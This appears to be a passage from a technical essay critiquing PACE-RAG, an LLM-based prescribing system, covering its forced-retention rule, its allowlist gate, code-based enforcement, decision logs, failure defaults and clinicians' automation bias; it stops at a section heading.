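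Codes are hard for language models to remember because most carry no meaning. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) found that models trained to match biomedical terms with identifiers could match new terms when the identifiers resembled words, as gene symbols do, but not when they were arbitrary numbers.

The first five characters of an ATC code identify a drug's class and the last two digits only number the drugs within it, which makes some errors harder to notice. A model might produce the correct prefix for dopamine agonists, N04BC, but the wrong final digits. Pramipexole is N04BC05 and cabergoline is N04BC06, so an error in one digit can replace a drug that is acceptable in valve disease with one that isn't, and ATC codes have no check digit to catch the error.

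### Which lookups belong in code

Ordinary code should handle every lookup that has a published answer. It should find the ingredient for a drug name, the class for an ingredient and the known interactions for a pair of drugs. A program can read these tables directly, so there is little reason to rely on a model's memory of them, even though newer models may remember more. Where a table gives several answers, as for finasteride, the code should report the ambiguity instead of picking one.

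A language model is more useful for reading names that no table contains, such as a misspelled entry in an old note. RxMap sensibly has the model suggest ingredients and the code find their identifiers. A hospital could process every name in its store this way in advance and have a pharmacist review the low-confidence matches. RxMap takes about 3.7 seconds per name and saves the results, so this would be practical even for a large store. The 31 Korean names are few enough to check by hand.

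Names in the model's draft need stricter treatment than names in a physician's note, because a misspelling in a note usually refers to a real drug, while an unknown name in a draft may be invented. If a second model is used to list the active ingredients of "velicapone", it may well return "entacapone", and the gate would then approve a drug that nobody proposed. The survey names that Korpela and colleagues used came from people's medication records, so their results don't show how often this would happen. When the code can't find a drafted name, the gate should reject it or refer it to a clinician rather than use a model to match it to a real drug.

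## Keeping the drugs a patient already takes

At a follow-up visit, most of the drugs prescribed are ones the patient already takes. Forced retention keeps them all without checking them, so it determines more of the list than the allowlist does.

### The case for keeping everything

Stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, warns that abruptly withdrawing Parkinson's drugs can cause acute akinesia, in which the patient can barely move, or neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a life-threatening reaction with fever and rigid muscles. It says that only a specialist, or staff who have consulted one, should adjust these drugs when someone with Parkinson's disease enters a hospital or care home.

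Another doctor may also have prescribed a drug for a reason the record doesn't mention. Normand and colleagues describe a woman with heart failure whose heart rate would have been left uncontrolled if she had stopped verapamil immediately.

Models also drop drugs by oversight. Although PACE-RAG's draft starts from the active history, it left out many drugs that physicians kept. Huh and colleagues counted how often each system made the same choice as the physician:

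| Existing drugs | Draft prompt alone | TreatRAG | PACE-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly kept, Korean data | 85.16% | 98.61% | 99.85% |
| Rightly stopped, Korean data | 18.75% | 3.47% | 1.39% |
| Rightly kept, Boston data | 49.45% | 43.08% | 93.40% |
| Rightly stopped, Boston data | 59.92% | 61.38% | 7.78% |

The first figure in the table shows that the draft kept 85.16% of the drugs that physicians kept in the Korean dataset. If PACE-RAG's model always followed the retention rule, its column would contain 100% and 0% for both datasets.

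These percentages don't show how many drugs physicians kept and how many they stopped. But Huh and colleagues also report the accuracy of all keep-or-stop decisions together, and the two sets of figures imply that physicians stopped about 10% of existing drugs in the Korean data and 35% in Boston. For every 100 existing drugs, that gives:

| | Rightly stopped | Wrongly stopped | Wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
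| Korean data, draft alone | 1.9 | 13.4 | 8.1 |
| Korean data, PACE-RAG | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Boston data, draft alone | 21 | 33 | 14 |
| Boston data, PACE-RAG | 3 | 4 | 32 |

On the Korean data, PACE-RAG avoids about 13 wrongful stops and gives up fewer than two correct ones, a very good tradeoff if the physicians were right. On the Boston data, it avoids 29 wrongful stops and gives up 18 correct ones.

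The draft was hardly better than chance at identifying which drugs the physician stopped. When it omitted a drug a Korean patient was taking, the physician had stopped that drug about 12% of the time, compared with 10% for a drug picked at random. In Boston the figures were 39% and 35%. Some of the Boston omissions may have been caused by a limit on output length. Huh and colleagues list a limit of 220 tokens for one of their two main models, Qwen3-8B. That is enough for perhaps 15 short lines, and some Boston patients received more than 15 drug classes.

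PACE-RAG is no better at deciding which existing drugs to keep than a program that keeps them all. Such a program would match the physicians on 90.0% of existing drugs in the Korean data and 65.3% in the Boston data, while PACE-RAG matched them on 89.99% and 63.67%.

Huh and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether the patient's record and the retrieved cases supported each change. GPT-4o labeled 724 removals by PACE-RAG and 4,821 by TreatRAG as unsupported. This check counts drugs a system stopped without good reason, but not drugs it should have stopped and didn't, so a system that never stopped a drug would get a perfect score.

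Another problem with the Boston figures is that the active history seems to be the list of drugs from the patient's previous hospital admission, which can include heparins and laxatives that nobody meant to continue at home. Many of the "stopped" drugs may have ended with that admission, and forced retention brings them back.

### The case against

Sometimes the right treatment is to stop a drug. *RxReduce* (Michaels, Evans and colleagues, 2026) defines deprescribing as the planned process of stopping drugs whose potential harm outweighs their potential benefit. Its example is proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Hospitals give them to intensive care patients to prevent stress ulcers, and patients often keep taking them after they no longer need them. Forced retention would renew such a drug at every visit.

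It can also leave a patient taking both an old drug and its intended replacement, such as two dopamine agonists. If a new drug interacts with an old one, the old one stays even when stopping it would be better.

Some harms have no good remedy except to reduce or stop the drug, so a program that can only add drugs can do little about them. For example, dopamine agonists can cause impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (Witt, Levin and colleagues, 2024), the German neurology society's guideline, reports that these drugs raise the risk by a factor of 2 to 3.5. In one study it cites, the compulsions disappeared in 80% of patients who reduced the dose and in all who stopped. The guideline advises against treating the disorder with drugs such as naltrexone, because the evidence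 is too weak.

### A worked example: new hallucinations

A hypothetical woman with Parkinson's disease takes levodopa and carbidopa, and her neurologist added pramipexole at her last visit. She now reports that she "sees children in the living room at night". She has no infection, and nothing else has changed. Any Parkinson's drug can cause hallucinations, but NICE says the risk is higher with dopamine agonists such as pramipexole, so pramipexole is the likely cause.

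Suppose the model's draft reflects this suspicion. It leaves out pramipexole and adds quetiapine, an antipsychotic, and the search finds patients whose physicians added quetiapine for similar hallucinations.

- H = {levodopa, carbidopa, pramipexole}
- D = {levodopa, carbidopa, quetiapine}
- A = {quetiapine}
- F = {levodopa, carbidopa, pramipexole, quetiapine}

The gate puts back pramipexole, which is probably causing the hallucinations, and adds quetiapine to treat them. Physicians call this a prescribing cascade. The two drugs also work against each other, because quetiapine blocks the dopamine receptors that pramipexole stimulates. The log records only that pramipexole was kept because it was in the active history.

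Witt and colleagues recommend instead that the physician first treat any infection or dehydration and reduce the drugs that may be responsible, and turn to an antipsychotic only if that fails. Among antipsychotics, they prefer clozapine. A meta-analysis they cite found that quetiapine did not relieve psychosis in Parkinson's disease and made patients' thinking worse, although physicians often use it because it needs less monitoring. NICE adds that hallucinations may need no treatment if the patient and family tolerate them well.

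But the draft was also wrong, because stopping pramipexole at once can cause a withdrawal syndrome. The neurologist would normally lower the dose in steps. PACE-RAG gives no doses, so it can include pramipexole or leave it out but can't recommend a gradual reduction.

If she also took rasagiline, the neurologist would have to decide which drug to reduce first. Rasagiline is an MAO-B inhibitor, a type of drug that slows the breakdown of dopamine. Witt and colleagues would reduce anticholinergics first, then amantadine, and would reduce MAO-B inhibitors before dopamine agonists. A Brazilian guideline, *Guidelines for Parkinson's disease management part II*, also starts with anticholinergics and then amantadine, but it puts dopamine agonists before MAO-B inhibitors. Witt and colleagues found no controlled trials of changing Parkinson's drugs to treat psychosis, so a program that automatically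 followed either guideline would make the choice look more certain than it is.

PACE-RAG's search wouldn't help with that choice, because it looks only for drugs that physicians added. If all seven retrieved patients had recovered after their neurologists cut back pramipexole, the allowlist would be empty and the clinician would learn nothing from those cases.

### Two versions of the rule

The method section of Huh and colleagues' paper permits removing a drug for a documented side effect or contraindication, which might let the gate stop pramipexole. The prompt in their appendix is stricter and forbids it: "NEVER miss or drop a drug from the Active History". The results fit the prompt much better. The system stopped only 1.39% of the drugs that Korean physicians stopped, and it should have stopped more if it acted on documented side effects.

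Even the looser rule might not help the woman in the example. Her note records hallucinations but doesn't list pramipexole as the cause. If the rule requires the note to name the drug as the cause, it works only after the physician has found the problem.

### How much of the score comes from old drugs

Copying the previous prescription nearly matches PACE-RAG's F1 on the Korean data, but not on the Boston data. Huh and colleagues also report a separate accuracy measure, on which copying scores higher than PACE-RAG on the Korean data (84.82 vs. 82.75).

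In another test, a language model revised the copied list using the patient's current record. F1 fell from 80.06 to 78.00 on the Korean data and from 40.57 to 34.62 on the Boston data. The model's changes moved the list further from what physicians prescribed, which is good evidence for a strong default of keeping existing drugs, at least with a small model.

In another test, Huh and colleagues removed the mandatory retention rule from PACE-RAG. F1 barely changed, going from 80.84 to 80.73 on the Korean data and from 47.22 to 47.46 on the Boston data. They conclude that the system's performance doesn't simply come from an instruction to keep the patient's current drugs.

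But the test is weak, because it removed only one of two instructions to keep old drugs. With the rule gone from the gate, the draft prompt still had an instruction to start from the active history and maintain it unless there was a reason to change it.

The Boston result suggests that the gate also kept restoring existing drugs. The draft alone had a recall of about 29% and an F1 of 34.20. If the gate had only deleted wrong drugs from that draft, F1 could not have risen above about 45, even with perfect precision. It reached 47.46, so the final prescriptions must have contained correct drugs that the drafts lacked. The full system correctly adds only 1.54% of newly prescribed classes, so most of these were probably existing drugs that the drafts had dropped. A fair test would remove every instruction about the active history and report the F1 and how many drugs the system kept and stopped.

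### Patients with no recorded history

For a patient without an active history, forced retention has nothing to keep. PACE-RAG does very badly with these patients:

| No recorded history | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean data, draft alone | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Korean data, TreatRAG | 0.264 | 0.600 | 0.356 |
| Korean data, PACE-RAG | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| Boston data, draft alone | 0.094 | 0.035 | 0.051 |
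| Boston data, TreatRAG | 0.518 | 0.194 | 0.247 |
| Boston data, PACE-RAG | 0.135 | 0.037 | 0.048 |

When a history is available, PACE-RAG scores well above TreatRAG, with an F1 of 0.840 against 0.601 on the Korean data and 0.563 against 0.385 on the Boston data.

Huh and colleagues don't give the size of the no-history group, but it probably consists of each test patient's first recorded visit, which would be 64 of the 767 Korean visits and 391 of the 1,094 Boston admissions. Weighted by those sizes, the precision and recall figures average close to the overall results for Llama 3.1 8B. If this is right, PACE-RAG makes almost no useful recommendations for more than a third of Boston admissions.

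On the Korean data, PACE-RAG's precision and recall for this group equal the draft's to four decimal places. A working gate would normally change at least one of them, because removing wrong drugs raises precision and removing right ones lowers recall. One explanation is that these drafts bypassed the gate. When there are no drugs to keep and the allowlist is empty, returning the draft unchanged is an easy way to avoid an empty prescription. If that happened, the patients for whom the model has the least information would not be protected by the safeguard.

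This is an inference, and the gate may have changed some prescriptions without affecting the scores. The scores appear to be averages over visits, and most of these visits had no correct drug. If the gate replaced one wrong drug with another on those visits, their scores would stay at zero. The F1 scores differ slightly (0.0264 and 0.0267), so the prescriptions may not have been identical. In Boston the gate clearly changed something, because precision rose from 9.4% to 13.5%.

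Differences in drug naming may explain part of the draft's low score. A model with no list to copy from might write "levodopa/carbidopa" as one drug, while the Korean records list two. TreatRAG gives its model similar cases that contain the hospital's drug names before the model writes.

### When the drug list is wrong

Forced retention protects the drugs on its list, which may not match what the patient takes. One Korean patient's note mentions aspirin and blood pressure medication from outside the hospital. The plans from the last three visits contain only amantadine, and so does PACE-RAG's prescription. Retention doesn't cover the aspirin because it isn't on the hospital's list. If the model had included aspirin in its draft, the gate would have treated it as new and removed it, since no patient in the store has it on record.

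In medication reconciliation, staff work out what a patient really takes by comparing drug lists from different sources and resolving the differences, usually when the patient enters or leaves a hospital. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested how well language models do one part of this job, picking out the current drugs from a long record. The records were in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, and each came from a simulated patient with at least ten years of prescriptions and between 1 and 16 active drugs. Pator gave five models 200 records, each in four layouts, for a total of 4,000 runs.

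Models missed active drugs more often than they listed drugs that were not active. Given records as raw FHIR data, Mistral-7B missed the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide in 34 of the 53 patients taking it. Its F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 when the records were rewritten as plain sentences with the active drugs first. Mistral-7B found 96% of active drugs when a patient had one, but only 24% when a patient had eleven. The length of the patient's history made no difference, so the difficulty seems to be writing out a long list rather than reading a long record.

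Llama 3.3 70B did far better, with an F1 of 0.996 on the raw data and almost no decline up to 16 drugs. But its F1 fell to 0.87 when the drugs were listed in date order, and in that layout it scored zero for 25 patients. Some of these errors were only formatting differences, because Pator counted a drug as correct only if the name matched exactly. Real records would be harder because they have missing fields and mistakes that the simulated ones lack.

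Forced retention does not protect a drug that is missing from the active history. That drug stays in the prescription only if the model drafts it and the allowlist contains it. If the record still shows a drug as active months after the patient stopped taking it, forced retention adds it back to the prescription.

The task in Pator's test didn't need a language model, because every record already labeled each drug as active or not. Ordinary code can select all the drugs labeled active. But it can't detect outdated labels or aspirin the patient buys at a pharmacy, so somebody has to ask the patient about these.

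Errors can also build up over time. In Huh and colleagues' tests, each visit starts from what physicians had prescribed, so a drug that the program wrongly kept disappears once the physician has stopped it. In real use, a clinician might accept the program's list, which would then become the active history for the next visit. Since the final prescription always contains the whole active history, the list could keep growing and would shrink only if a person removed a drug.

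### Softer rules

A system can protect existing drugs without making every one permanent. The table applies five possible rules to the woman with hallucinations:

| Rule | What happens to pramipexole | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the draft | It stops at once | An oversight can stop a needed drug |
| Keep everything | It stays, with no warning | Harmful drugs stay too |
| Remove only on documented harm | It stays unless the note blames it | Misses causes that nobody has noticed |
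| Keep by default and flag for review | It stays, with a warning | Too many flags |
| Propose continue, reduce or stop | The clinician sees a proposal to reduce it, if the model gets it right | Wrong advice may persuade the clinician |

Evidence from emergency care supports flagging drugs over removing them automatically. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the records of 92 patients aged 65 or over, who took a total of 626 oral drugs. Experts had chosen 81 criteria from the Beers Criteria and two similar lists. The model first looked for criteria that concerned each drug, then used the patient's record to decide whether to recommend stopping it. Two medical students did the same, and emergency physicians settled disagreements between the students and the model.

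GPT-4o was right 83% of the time when it classified a criterion as being about one of the patient's drugs, but only 47% of the time when it recommended stopping the drug. Most of the errors came from complicated conditions and exceptions in the criteria or from missing information. In one case, the model recommended stopping warfarin because a blood test showed slow clotting, which is warfarin's intended effect.

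Having a person review the cases where GPT-4o reported low confidence helped only slightly, because its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, since the physicians didn't review cases where the model and the students agreed. This version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and newer models may judge exceptions better. Still, a model that can identify which drugs should be reviewed is useful even if it can't be trusted to stop them.

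RxReduce takes the last approach in the table, for proton pump inhibitors only. It searches the patient's own notes for a reason to continue the drug, whereas PACE-RAG searches other patients' records for drugs to add. It then applies a published decision guide and recommends continuing, deprescribing or stopping, with an explanation that cites the record, but the clinician decides. In a test on 43 cases, 6 of them invented, RxReduce gave the correct recommendation in 37. Michaels and colleagues also used these cases for development, so the result probably overstates its accuracy. The approach also needs a decision guide for each class of drug.

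PACE-RAG could adopt a flagging rule, but it shouldn't flag every existing drug missing from the draft. That would produce about 15 flags per 100 existing drugs on the Korean data and 54 per 100 on the Boston data, and most would be wrong. The draft also contains reasons only for the drugs it includes, so a clinician couldn't tell whether a missing drug was stopped deliberately or left out by mistake.

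A better prompt would make the model write "keep", "reduce" or "stop" for every existing drug, with a reason. Ordinary code could then restore any drug the model had skipped. A drug marked "reduce" or "stop" would stay on the list, with the reason beside it, until a clinician decided. For longer lists, the program could prompt the model about one drug at a time, as Socrates and colleagues did to prevent omissions.

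Some flags don't need a language model's judgment. Specialists could write a table that links symptoms to the drugs and drug classes that often cause them. For example, the table could link hallucinations to anticholinergics, amantadine and dopamine agonists. Once the program had identified hallucinations in the note, code could check the active history against the table and flag the pramipexole, even if the model had not flagged it.

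## Enforcing the rules and logging the decisions

In PACE-RAG, a language model applies all the rules for keeping, adding and removing drugs. Huh and colleagues put the rules in a prompt, where they instruct the model to carry out a two-step algorithm "mechanically" and add, "Do not overthink." With this approach, called instructed enforcement, the model usually follows a clear instruction, but nothing guarantees that it will. In programmed enforcement, ordinary code applies the rules and always gives the same result for the same input.

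### The gate as a program

Once a program has normalized the drug names, the gate doesn't need a language model. The whole rule fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
final = copy of active_history
for each drug in active_history:
    log drug as "kept"

for each distinct drug in draft that is not in active_history:
    if drug is in allowlist:
        add drug to final
        log drug as "added"
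    else:
        log drug as "removed"
```

These lines only compare names, which code does exactly. A language model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Huh and colleagues used temperatures of 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the same draft and allowlist could produce different prescriptions on different runs.

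Other steps do need judgment, although code can check some of the results:

| Step | What needs judgment | What code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Write the draft | Reading the notes and proposing treatment | Check that the output is a list of names |
| Choose search phrases | Deciding which problems are new or worse | Check that each phrase appears word for word in the note |
| Build the allowlist | Working out why physicians added a drug | Check that each drug appears in the retrieved records |
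| Normalize names | Reading misspelled or unusual names | Look up all the others |
| Apply the gate | Nothing | Everything |
| Review existing drugs | Deciding whether a drug is doing harm | Flag known links between drugs and symptoms |

Checking the allowlist is especially important because PACE-RAG uses one model throughout. A model that invented "velicapone" for the draft might also put that name on the list, and even a perfectly coded gate would then approve it. The prompt for this step tells the model not to invent names, but the model may not follow it. Code could enforce the rule by deleting any name on the allowlist that the retrieved records don't contain.

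TDM-AID, a tool that helps pharmacists adjust doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, divides the work between coded calculations and a language model. Apolitical, a website for public servants, summarizes a test of the tool on 30 past cases from a Malaysian hospital. The calculations were always correct, while the parts that relied on the language model varied in performance.

### Signs that the instructions leak

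A model that always followed the rules and received the complete active history would never drop an existing drug. The Korean results come close to this, but in Boston the model dropped about 7 of every 100 existing drug classes.

These losses look accidental. The system dropped nearly the same share of the classes that physicians kept (6.6%) as of those they stopped (7.8%). If the gate had been following the looser rule on documented harm, it should have dropped far more of the classes that physicians stopped.

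But in some of the apparent violations, the model may have kept a class and changed its name. Boston classes have names such as "Angiotensin II receptor blockers (ARBs), plain", and exact scoring would count a shortened version as a missing drug.

Qwen3-8B's output limit may also have cut the gate's answer short, as it may have done with the drafts. The gate has to write each class twice, once in the prescription and once in the log, so 15 classes would take roughly 300 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 220. The prompt and output together were also limited to 4,096 tokens, so the software may have cut off some long histories before they reached the model. Code would make the same error if it received an incomplete history, but it would copy the names exactly and write long lists in full.

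Long lists can be difficult for models even without such limits. Klang, Omar and colleagues (*Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, 2026) gave a single AI agent batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. Its accuracy fell from 73.1% with 5 tasks to 16.6% with 80. When a coordinating program gave each task to a separate agent, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 65.3%. Copying a drug list is easier than most of these tasks, but these results may help explain why Boston fared worse. Huh and colleagues' threshold for a complex prescription is more than 15 classes in the Boston data and more than two drugs in the Korean data.

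The gate may also admit drugs that are not on the allowlist. When GPT-4o checked each change for support, it found 631 unsupported additions by PACE-RAG and 639 by TreatRAG, which has no gate. A gate that admitted only drugs from similar cases should have allowed far fewer. Some of the 631 may reflect errors in building the allowlist or mistakes by GPT-4o. Others may have come from patients with no recorded history, whose drafts seem to have bypassed the gate.

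### A change of wording

Huh and colleagues also tested simpler prompts on the Boston data, changing one step at a time. F1 was 47.37 with a simpler prompt for choosing search phrases and 47.86 with a simpler prompt for building the allowlist, both slightly above the full system's 47.22. F1 fell to 43.76 with a simpler gate prompt.

The simpler gate prompt describes the same two steps but leaves out most of the warnings, the fallback for empty prescriptions, and the rules that make the log agree with the prescription. It also requires a reason in each log entry.

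Huh and colleagues conclude that the system doesn't depend on careful prompt wording, because all three versions still beat the comparison methods, the best of which, TreatRAG, scored 41.12. That conclusion is fair for the first two steps. But changing the gate's prompt lowered the score by 3.46 points, more than the 2.43 points lost when random cases replaced similar ones.

The missing fallback may explain part of the drop. The added reasons also make the output longer, so the model may have reached its token limit sooner. Huh and colleagues don't report how many existing drugs the system kept with the simpler prompt, which would help identify the cause. With programmed enforcement, the wording of a prompt could not affect the gate, so asking for reasons could not cause it to lose drugs.

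### How code fails

One entry in the failure register for the experimental medication-review system shows why its developer moved rules into code. The model left one of a patient's ten drugs out of a care plan, and the resulting round of revisions made the run last 41 minutes instead of the usual 11–13. The developer then had code list every active drug before the model began, and in later runs the model covered all of them on its first attempt.

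But other entries describe failures in the code itself:

| Problem | What happened |
|---|---|
| Never connected | The model gave a patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in another. A function to calculate the age already existed, but no agent used its result. |
| Lost in a revision | A rewrite of the safety checks accidentally deleted one for a dangerous interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. |
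| Incomplete | The gate for high-risk drugs covered only warfarin and digoxin. |
| Misread the model | Code that looked for the word "dissent" found it in an explanation and recorded an agreement as a disagreement. |

An allowlist gate could fail in any of these ways without anyone noticing. If a developer wrote the gate but never connected it, drafts would go straight to the clinician, and most would look normal.

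The code was very consistent when it was connected. One rule gives the highest urgency rating to any patient with symptoms of digoxin poisoning and too much of the drug in their blood. In 37.5% of runs on one such patient, the agent that reviews care plans raised no objection, which on its own would have led to the lowest rating, but the code gave the highest rating in every run.

Some of the system's other checks never triggered in 81 runs, so the developer had verified them only by tracing through the code. A hospital should test its gate with drafts that contain invented drugs, synonyms and very long drug lists, and repeat the tests after every change.

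Code can also work as written but run at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that reminds physicians to verify a new patient's home medications. It went off when physicians opened the medication list before the pharmacists had finished their part. A gate that ran that early would have a similar problem, because it would treat drugs missing from the list as new.

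### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes the gate cannot reach a decision, for example because the search server is down. A gate fails open if it then lets the drug through, and fails closed if it blocks the drug. Each choice has a clinical cost:

| What goes wrong | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| The search doesn't run | New drugs reach the patient unchecked | The patient gets no new treatment |
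| The gate doesn't recognize a drafted name | An invented drug may get through | A misspelling may cost the patient a needed drug |
| The gate's output breaks off | The unchecked draft may become the prescription | The patient may lose every drug, including existing ones |
| The active history doesn't load | The program treats existing drugs as new and may drop them | The patient waits until someone supplies the list |

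If the system can't verify a recommendation for a new drug, it should usually block the recommendation, provided that a clinician is told promptly. A patient with a serious infection may need a new antibiotic within hours, so blocking it without telling anyone could do more harm than letting an unchecked suggestion through.

Drugs a patient already takes need a different default, because blocking the whole prescription could abruptly stop a Parkinson's drug. If the gate fails, the program should show the last confirmed drug list and ask a clinician to check it.

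The program also needs to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that never ran. Both leave the allowlist empty, but if the search never ran, the clinician should try it again.

Defaults like these are easy to overlook. In the register, one piece of code rated any safety concern with an unrecognized label as medium urgency. The developer changed the default to the highest rating so that an unfamiliar label could no longer make a serious concern look moderate.

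### What the log records

PACE-RAG's Boston prompt requires every drafted class to appear in the decision log. Classes in the active history are logged as kept, and each of the others must appear exactly once, as added or removed. A removed class must not be in the prescription, and every class in the prescription must be logged as kept or added. The Korean prompt doesn't require an entry for every new drug in the draft, so a refused drug could be left out of the log.

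A short program can check whether the log and the prescription agree. Suppose a patient takes levodopa, carbidopa and amantadine. The model drafts levodopa, carbidopa, opicapone and safinamide, and only opicapone is on the allowlist. The model acting as the gate then produces this:

| Drug | Entry in the log | In the final prescription? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levodopa | Kept | Yes | Consistent |
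| Carbidopa | Kept | Yes | Consistent |
| Amantadine | Kept | No | Contradiction |
| Opicapone | Added | Yes | Consistent |
| Safinamide | Removed | Yes | Contradiction |

The program catches both errors. Without it, a clinician who read only the log would think the patient was still getting amantadine and would not get safinamide.

But the check works only because the log happens to be right. If the model had logged safinamide as added, the log and the prescription would agree and both would be wrong. To catch that, the program has to compare both with the active history, the draft and the allowlist. Those three inputs are enough for the program to work out the correct prescription itself, so there is no reason to use the model's version.

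In the medication-review system, the reviewing agent's report sometimes seemed to both approve a care plan and raise a serious safety concern. The developer traced this to code that misread the report, and added a rule that deletes the concern whenever the verdict is approval. This spares the pharmacist a confusing message, but it would hide a real concern if the code had misread the verdict rather than the concern. Sending contradictory cases to the pharmacist would be safer.

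### What the log leaves out

The log omits drugs that the model never drafted, and it doesn't show why a refused drug was missing from the allowlist. The drug may have been absent from the store or ranked too low in the search, or the model that read the records may have left it off the list.

A fuller log would help tell these apart. It could include the search phrases, the retrieved records with their similarity scores, the whole allowlist, and each drug name before and after normalization. An investigator would also need to know which versions of the model, code and store were used. Even this log would not show what was missing from the store.

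Reasons are harder to record truthfully. When code applies the rule, it can log the exact condition behind the decision, such as "in the active history". That entry is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the drug suits the patient. A model's explanation can be fuller but may have little to do with the decision.

For example, the summary that Huh and colleagues published for the patient with the numb leg describes the patient as stable and amantadine, which PACE-RAG continued, as effective for parkinsonism, "particularly for dyskinesia" (involuntary movements). But the published notes from this visit and the previous three don't mention dyskinesia, and the same summary warns that long-term use of amantadine may cause it. The gate's rule, by contrast, would have kept amantadine on the list whatever the notes contained.

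Citations can also be unreliable. In the medication-review system, code compared the 53 quotations in the model's first drafts with the retrieved evidence. It passed 24 and corrected another 24 that were paraphrases presented as exact quotations or had words missing. The other 5 came from a different source than the one cited. None of the 53 was invented. The developer judged that no wrong citation would have misled a pharmacist, but the test included only four synthetic patients.

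### How clinicians respond to alerts

The last premise of the safety argument is that a reviewer can use the log to catch the remaining errors. Experience with hospital alerts suggests that many reviewers would barely look at it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports a 98% override rate for 850,672 medication alerts that year.

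Many of these overrides were probably right, because hospital software gives many false alarms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. But clinicians who dismiss dozens of useless alerts may also dismiss an important one.

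The records of these overrides show that a reviewer may learn little from a log. The most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", a stock phrase that doesn't mention an allergy. In the study of medication alerts, researchers checked 65 overrides by hand and found that the extracted data matched the patient's chart in only 88% of cases, because some alerts were missing from the chart.

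Alerts that block a prescription have much more effect than those that only warn. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compares three levels of alert at one hospital:

| Type of alert | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

These figures don't show how many alerts were correct. But the study recommends mandatory alerts for contraindications and suggests that reminders are enough for drugs that don't match the patient's recorded condition. PACE-RAG does almost the opposite, blocking a new drug that lacks support for the condition but not checking for contraindications.

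Marking every existing drug as kept also makes the log long. For a hospital patient with 15 drug classes, a clinician could miss one important refusal among 15 routine entries. The program could show only the changes by default. It could also list refused names that appear in no drug dictionary separately from real drugs that lack support, since a clinician needs to consider only the real drugs.

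### When the advice is wrong

Even a clinician who reads the log carefully may accept a wrong answer, because people tend to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the bias's strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with a drug decision. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it.

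The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, so they could have discovered that the labels were wrong. They still treated 89% of patients labeled "high" and only 56% of those labeled "low". Afterward they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment the treatment had no effect, and the physicians did not notice.

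Real physicians know much more about their patients, so these results may exaggerate the problem. But a gate could cause a similar problem. If clinicians usually accept its refusals, they will rarely see what happens when a patient gets a refused drug, so they will have little chance to learn that a refusal was wrong.

Showing the evidence helps, but it can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

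The citations made a large difference to whether physicians changed their minds:

| Situation | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician ended up right | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician stayed right | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so asking clinicians for their own plan first would not fully solve the problem. The lower row contains only 48 decisions, and the physicians judged whether a citation supported the answer. Doubt about their own answer might have made a citation seem more convincing. Even so, the finding is worrying for a decision log, because the entry "added: found in similar cases" works much like a supporting citation and can be true of a drug that is wrong for this patient.

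Other studies had mixed results. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. When the software hid its wrong diagnosis, physicians still gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47. The difference could be due to chance, and some cases are hard for both physicians and software.

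Clinicians also reject good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of a language model assistant in which experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions justified. A reviewer may therefore approve a bad drug that the gate let through and ignore a useful warning about an existing one.

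### What prescribers say they want

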